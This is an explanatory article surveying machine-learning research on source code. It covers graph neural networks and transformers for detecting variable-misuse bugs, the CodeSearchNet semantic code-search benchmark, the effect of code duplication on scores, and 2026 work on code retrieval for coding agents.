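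Allamanis and colleagues suspect that someone copied line 2 and forgot to change the name. A compiler would not report the mistake, because both variables have a suitable type and line 5 uses `first`. The mistake was also in test code, which developers rarely test. RavenDB's developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.

For the main experiment, the team collected 29 popular C# projects from GitHub, with about 2.9 million lines of code. They kept three projects out of training to test the network on unfamiliar code. The network had to fill in each blank with the variable that the programmer had used, with an average of 3.8 alternatives of an acceptable type.

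| Accuracy | Variable misuse: seen projects | Variable misuse: unseen projects | Variable naming: seen projects | Variable naming: unseen projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best sequence baseline | 73.7% | 60.2% | 42.9% | 23.4% |
| Program graph with GGNN | 85.5% | 78.2% | 53.6% | 44.0% |

The baseline was a recurrent network that read the tokens around every use of each variable, so it already had some information about structure. The difference was larger on unseen projects. In the naming task, the network had to work out a variable's exact name from how the program used it. The paper's introduction gives 32.9% for this task, perhaps left over from an earlier draft, while its results table gives 53.6%.

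The network's accuracy on variable misuse fell from 85.5% to 55.3% when the graph kept only its Child and NextToken edges, and to 78.4% when it kept every edge except those two. Removing the text labels from the nodes reduced accuracy only slightly, from 85.5% to 84.3%. This is slightly at odds with the group's expectation, based on the naturalness hypothesis, that names would help a lot. Names did matter for the naming task, where removing the labels reduced accuracy from 53.6% to 31.8%.

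### From test scores to real bugs

A network can be good at filling in blanks but poor at finding bugs. Almost every variable in finished software is already correct, so when the network's prediction differs from the programmer's choice, the prediction is usually wrong. If 10 out of 10,000 variables are wrong, a network that is right 85% of the time would predict a different variable for about 1,500 of the correct ones.

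Looking only at the most confident disagreements helps. Allamanis and colleagues reviewed a sample of the top 500 in RavenDB and in Roslyn, Microsoft's C# compiler, and found three bugs in each. One of the Roslyn bugs could crash Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment. They didn't give the size of the sample, so readers can't work out how many false alarms they reviewed for each bug.

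Four years later, part of the same team published *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021), which presented BugLab, a method that trains two models against each other. A selector inserts a bug into working Python code, and a detector tries to find and repair it or to recognise that the code has no bug. The selector learns to choose the bugs that are hardest for the detector. The bugs include variable misuse, swapped arguments, wrong operators (such as `<` for `>`) and wrong constants.

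The researchers also collected 2,374 real bugs by searching the histories of Python packages for small corrections and checking them by hand. Over half were variable misuses.

| How the graph network was trained | Planted bugs found and repaired | Real bugs found and repaired |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed set of random bugs | 62.4% | 20.0% |
| On a changing supply of random bugs | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| With the learned selector | 69.6% | 24.2% |
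| With the selector and harmless rewrites of the code | 70.3% | 26.4% |

The selector made almost no difference on planted bugs but helped with real ones. The best version still missed or failed to repair nearly three-quarters of the real bugs, which suggests earlier results on planted bugs were too optimistic.

The team ran the detector on popular Python packages and checked 1,000 of its warnings. Nineteen were real, previously unknown bugs, but about 98% were false alarms, a rate the researchers called impractical. Many warnings concerned constants that were default settings, such as how often to retry a network request. Others proposed a change that made no difference, such as replacing one variable with another that referred to the same object. The detector may have learned to do this from the selector, because some of the "bugs" the selector planted didn't change what the program did.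 In the planted-bug test, the detector recognised only 53.8% of the bug-free functions as correct.

### Graphs against transformers

The 2017 comparison was with recurrent networks, which transformers would soon replace. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every token can use information from every other token at each step, whereas in a GGNN with eight steps, information travels at most eight edges. In *Global Relational Models of Source Code*, Hellendoorn, Maniatis and colleagues (2020) tested at Google whether code models needed the graph, the wider reach or both.

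They built two kinds of hybrid. "Sandwich" models alternate message passing with layers that read the tokens in order. GREAT is a transformer with information about edges added to it. An ordinary transformer computes a score for each pair of tokens, which controls how much token $i$ takes from token $j$. GREAT adds a learned term $b_{ij}$ that depends on the type of edge between them:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(q_i + b_{ij})\,k_j}{\sqrt{N}}$$

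Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens, and $N$ is the length of each list. The test was to find and repair a planted variable misuse in a Python function of up to 250 tokens.

| Model | Correctly judged whether there was a bug | Found and repaired the bug | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 71.8% | 44.4% | 31 hours |
| GGNN | 81.4% | 64.0% | 241 hours |
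| Transformer | 75.9% | 67.7% | 42 hours |
| Recurrent sandwich | 82.5% | 75.8% | 109 hours |
| GREAT | 80.1% | 76.4% | 120 hours |

The plain transformer repaired more bugs than the GGNN after about a sixth of the training time, but it was worse at judging whether there was a bug. Hellendoorn and colleagues think the transformer learns to infer many of the links that a program graph supplies. It evidently didn't infer all of them, because adding the graph's edges raised its repair score by almost nine points. Every model did much worse on 161 real bugs from GitHub. The recurrent sandwich had the best precision, with 28.6% of its proposed repairs correct, compared with 17.7% for the GGNN and 15.8% for the transformer.

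In the BugLab experiments, however, the graph network did better than GREAT. It found and repaired 26.4% of the real bugs, compared with GREAT's 23.2%, and on planted bugs the gap was five points. Allamanis and colleagues had written their own version of GREAT and confirmed that it matched the published results on the original data. They suggest that GREAT may have done worse because it handled longer code poorly, or because it had only tokens while the graph network also had nodes for syntax and symbols. Their graph network also beat CuBERT, an early language model trained on code. When they adjusted CuBERT to catch the same share of variable misuses as the graph network, 61% of its warnings were right, compared with 74% of the graph network's.

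Graphs have a clearer advantage when the question is about connections. *PROGRAML* (Cummins, Fisches and colleagues, 2020) applied message passing to the simplified code that compilers use internally. One task was to find which instructions a program can reach from a given starting point, as in the example of $s$ and $t$. A graph network only has to pass a mark along the edges, whereas a recurrent network has to store a growing list of places as it processes the code. Across five such analyses, the system had an average F1 score of 94.0 out of 100. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the correct answers that a system finds. Compilers can already do these analyses exactly, so the result is evidence about what the network can represent. The practical value lies in other tasks, such as choosing which processor should run a program.

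### Graph networks and language models in 2026

Small size is now one of the main arguments for graph networks. In *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*, Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 1.1 million parameters, or learned numbers, to detect security flaws in C and C++ functions. On projects not used in training, the graph network had an F1 score of 18.2, just ahead of the best language model in the comparison at 17.2, but about five out of six of the graph network's warnings were wrong. When the training and test functions came from the same mix of projects, the language model led by 48.3 to 40.4. The language models had only 60 to 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the results don't show how a graph network would compare with a leading model of 2026.

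*Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph network to choose which code a language model should read to detect malicious Python packages. In these packages, a few harmful lines may be hidden among thousands of ordinary ones. The graph has a node for each function, class and file, with edges for calls and other dependencies. If the graph network classifies a package as malicious, a second procedure finds the parts of the graph that contributed most to that decision, and the language model examines only those parts.

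On the team's own dataset, GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, was 90.4% accurate alone, and the graph network was 92.2% accurate. Together they reached 95.6%. Most of the improvement came from large packages, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4%. It was already more accurate on small ones. Adding the graph network also helped two newer models, Qwen3.5Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on part of the dataset.

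Language models can also reduce the false alarms that made BugLab impractical by working with conventional analysis tools, without a graph network. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 433 warnings from an in-house bug finder at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Developers had judged 328 of them to be false, and checking a warning by hand took 10 to 20 minutes on average. The most effective method used static analysis to work out the conditions under which the program could reach the suspected bug, and a language model to judge whether those conditions were possible. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real bugs. None of the methods tested cost more than 12 cents per warning. Most did worst on null-pointer warnings, which concern a basic failure of memory safety and made up about half of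 all the warnings Tencent had recorded.

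## Searching code in plain language: the CodeSearchNet challenge

Programmers often need code that somebody has already written, but they may not know what its author called it. Semantic code search finds such code from a description in ordinary language. Keyword search has trouble with this because a query and its answer may have few words in common. *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the query "read JSON data", where JSON is a common data format. A correct result might be a function called `deserialize_JSON_obj_from_stream`, which shares only the word "JSON" with the query.

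Researchers also had no good way to measure progress. Some made do with small datasets from related tasks, such as forum questions paired with code from the answers. GitHub's *Introducing the CodeSearchNet challenge* (2019) contrasts this with research on natural language, which had a standard set of tests, GLUE. GitHub and the Cambridge group therefore released a large dataset for training, a smaller set of human ratings for testing, and several baseline models. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking machine learning experiments, hosted a public leaderboard.

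### Comments in place of queries

Experts could not label enough examples to train a large neural network at a reasonable cost. The team instead used the comments that programmers write to document their functions. One example, shortened here, comes from a program for downloading videos:

```python
def get_vid_from_url(url):
    """Extracts video ID from URL."""
    return match1(url, ...) or parse_query_param(url, 'v') or ...
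```

The comment in the second line stands in for a search query, and the function is the correct result.

The team collected code from open-source projects on GitHub that at least one other project used, leaving out any whose licence didn't permit redistribution. This produced about 6.5 million functions in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby, of which 2.3 million had documentation. Several filters then made the pairs more like real searches:

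- The team cut each comment down to its first paragraph, because queries are short.
- They removed pairs with a comment of fewer than three tokens or a function of fewer than three lines.
- They removed functions with "test" in their names, constructors (which set up new objects) and standard methods such as `toString`.
- They looked for groups of near-identical functions and kept one from each.

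About two million pairs remained. The team used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. According to the project's README, as reproduced on ecosyste.ms, all code from the same repository went into the same set.

### Why duplicates matter

Programmers copy files from each other, so a random split can put the same file in both the training data and the test data. Memorizing that file then raises a model's score. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time on new files and 90% of the time on files it was trained on. If a fifth of the test files are also in the training data, it will score 58%.

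Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, measured duplication in ten datasets. His tool compared the names and literal values, such as numbers and text strings, in each pair of files. It divided the number of distinct items the files shared by the number of distinct items that appeared in either one. It treated two files as duplicates if the result was above 0.8 and a similar measure, which also counted repetitions, was above 0.7. Allamanis checked 200 matches by hand and found no mistakes.

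The creators of all ten datasets had tried to remove exact copies, but the share of duplicates still ranged from 4.7% in a small Java collection to 68.7% in Concode, a dataset of single Java functions. He then tested several models with and without the duplicates that appeared in both training and test data.

| Task | Score with duplicates | Score without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token in JavaScript | 55.1% | 49.1% |
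| The same, counting only names | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Naming JavaScript variables | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Naming Java functions (F1) | 51.0 | 44.7 |

Duplicates inflated scores most for predicting names, because a rare name is hard to predict unless the model has seen the file before. They also inflated the scores of larger models more, since these can memorise more, so comparisons could be unfair to smaller models. Keeping each project in one part of the data helped but wasn't enough. In a large Java collection, it reduced the share of test files with a copy in the training data from 24.1% to 8.9%.

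Duplicated code had little effect on the group's own results on variable misuse. Only 0.5% of the test positions in that dataset were duplicates, because the copied files were mostly generated automatically and contained few variables to choose between.

### One space for queries and code

The CodeSearchNet baselines turn queries and functions into embeddings of 128 numbers. One encoder network handles the queries, and each programming language has its own encoder for code. To search, the system computes the query's embedding and returns the functions with the closest embeddings. Searching is fast because the system can compute the embeddings of all the functions in advance. A model that examined the query and each function together could be more accurate but would be slower.

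Training uses batches of $N$ matching pairs, each with a function $c_i$ and its comment $d_i$. The score for a comment and a function is the inner product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. With $E_q$ as the query encoder and $E_c$ as the code encoder, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln \frac{\exp\big(E_c(c_i)^\top E_q(d_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(E_c(c_j)^\top E_q(d_i)\big)}$$

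Suppose a comment scores 4 with its own function and 2 and 1 with the other two in the batch. The probability of the correct match is $e^4/(e^4+e^2+e^1) = 0.84$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.84$, or about 0.17. Gradient descent reduces the loss by moving the comment and its function closer together and the other functions further away.

Husain and colleagues tried four kinds of encoder. The simplest, a neural bag of words, learns an embedding for each word and combines the embeddings without regard to order. The others were a convolutional network, which processes short stretches of tokens, a recurrent network, and a network based on self-attention, the mechanism used in transformers. For comparison, the team ran ElasticSearch, a keyword search engine, with its default settings.

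### Two tests with different winners

In the first test, a model received a comment from the test data and had to pick out the matching function from among 999 others. The score was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the correct function's position in the model's ranking, so second place counts as 0.5.

The second test, which was closer to real use, had 99 queries based on Bing searches that had often led people to code. The neural models and ElasticSearch together returned ten functions for each query in each language. Volunteers with programming experience rated these from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact match). The measure was normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which adds up the ratings of the results, with less weight for those further down the list, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order.

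| Model | Documentation test (MRR) | Rated queries (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural bag of words | 0.617 | 0.574 |
| Convolutional network | 0.621 | 0.404 |
| Recurrent network | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| Self-attention | 0.701 | 0.493 |
| ElasticSearch | – | 0.337 |

Self-attention scored highest on the documentation test, but the bag of words scored highest on the rated queries. Husain and colleagues explain this by the difference between comments and searches. Someone writing a comment has usually just written the function and tends to use the same vocabulary as the code, while someone searching hasn't seen the code. A powerful model can learn how programmers document their code, which improves its score on the documentation test but doesn't help with the rated queries. The bag of words does little more than match words, which turned out to be very useful for search.

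Another result suggests that the problem was mainly on the code side. A system that used self-attention for the queries and a bag of words for the code scored 0.566, almost as high as the system that used a bag of words for both. The two tests also had different wrong answers. In the documentation test, most of the 999 other functions probably had nothing to do with the comment, whereas the rated set contained only functions that the search systems had proposed for the query.

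The human ratings also have limits. There were 4,026 ratings, including 2,089 for Python but only 166 for Go. Raters agreed moderately on the 891 pairs of query and function that had more than one rating, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The NDCG scores in the table cover only functions that somebody had rated. The bag of words still led self-attention by 0.340 to 0.240 when NDCG was calculated over the whole corpus, but that score gives a system no credit for finding a good function that nobody rated.

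Rok Novosel, an outside participant in the challenge, found an indexing bug that had significantly changed the first published scores. The figures above come from the third version of the paper, in which Husain and colleagues thank him. They still write there that ElasticSearch performed best of all the baselines, although in their table it scores below every neural model except the recurrent one. The sentence is probably left over from before the correction, in which case the bug had made ordinary keyword search appear to perform best.

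Some volunteers gave low ratings to code that worked but was insecure or hard to read. A common complaint was that a search returned the inverse of the function they wanted, such as `stringToInt` for "convert int to string". The baselines processed code as a sequence of tokens and made no explicit use of data flow, which Husain and colleagues listed as an open problem.

### After the leaderboard

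The competition lasted less than a year. Allamanis closed it and published the human ratings on 4 September 2020, according to CodeSearchNet's file history. GitHub has since archived the repository. ir-datasets' *Dataset Card for codesearchnet/challenge* lists all 99 queries and 4,006 ratings in the public version of the test, slightly fewer ratings than the paper reports.

The dataset stayed in use much longer. CodeBERT, an early language model for code, was trained on it and outperformed the challenge's baselines. Two traditional keyword methods beat several of the older neural models on the documentation data, so keyword search was better than ElasticSearch's score had suggested. Horváth and Pietriková (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic and Quality-Aware Retrieval for Source Code Repositories*, still credit CodeSearchNet with formalising the task.

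Horváth and Pietriková also tested taking code quality into account, as Husain and colleagues had proposed after the volunteers' complaints. They had a language model grade 3,839 pieces of student code on qualities such as readability and error handling. Ordinary embedding search was still the best method overall, and the grades helped most when the query explicitly asked about quality. The test had only 15 queries, all on introductory C assignments.

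### Finding the code to change

A coding agent, a language model that carries out programming tasks, has a harder search problem than the one in CodeSearchNet. It may start from a bug report and have to find every place in a large project that needs to change. *CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models on both kinds of search. The first level consists of older code-search tasks, with about 60% of its queries from CodeSearchNet. The second uses 5,061 real bug reports and other requests. For each one, a model searches the project as it was just before the change and must find the code that the developers then edited.

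| NDCG for the top ten results, out of 100 | Older code-search tasks | Finding the code to edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 71.7 | 20.3 |
| SweRankEmbed-Large | 45.4 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B after extra training | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The drop from 71.7 to 20.3 only roughly measures how much harder the second level is, because the two levels have different queries and different numbers of correct results. The order of the models is more informative. SweRankEmbed-Large, which its developers had trained to find the code behind reported issues, did much worse than Qwen3 on the older tasks but slightly better at finding code to edit. In 2019, too, the model that did best on the convenient test did not do best on the realistic one.

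The extra training in the last row used 53,301 descriptions of past changes, paired with the code each change affected, from projects that weren't in the test. It made the model better at finding code to edit and worse at the older tasks. This fits Husain and colleagues' explanation of their own results, that the training data has to resemble the searches people actually make.

Today's coding agents often search code without embeddings. Zhang and colleagues note that agents such as OpenHands and SWE-agent rely heavily on command-line tools such as `grep`, which finds exact text, and narrow the search by reading files. Mismatched vocabulary is less of a problem for an agent than for a single keyword search, because the agent can try another word when the first one fails.

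### Finding code that works

In *EXECRETRIEVAL*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) asked whether embedding models can distinguish correct code from almost identical code with a bug. They collected 939 Python tasks, each with one correct function and, in nearly every case, four copies with a single small edit, such as a wrong comparison. A language model wrote the functions and the bugs, and the researchers ran tests to confirm that every correct version passed and every altered one failed.

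The best system, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, always placed the correct function in the top ten but ranked it first for only 33% of the queries. Choosing at random among the five versions would give about 20%. When the system ranked a wrong function first, that function was one of the buggy copies 99.4% of the time. The system ranked the correct function first for 67.8% of queries when only one of the query's buggy copies was left in the collection, and for 99.3% when all of them were removed.

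This is closely related to the volunteers' complaint about inverse functions. A function that converts text to numbers has much the same vocabulary as one that converts numbers to text, and a function with one wrong operator has almost the same text as the correct one. In both cases the embedding captures the subject of the code much better than its behaviour. The newer test makes this weakness easier to measure because it runs each result to check it, and each wrong version has a known error.

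Kapoor and Khan planted the near-copies deliberately, and nobody has measured how often real searches return both a working function and a broken copy of it. Copied code is common on GitHub, so the situation is plausible. Embedding search is usually only the first step, though, and a coding agent can test the top ten results before using one.
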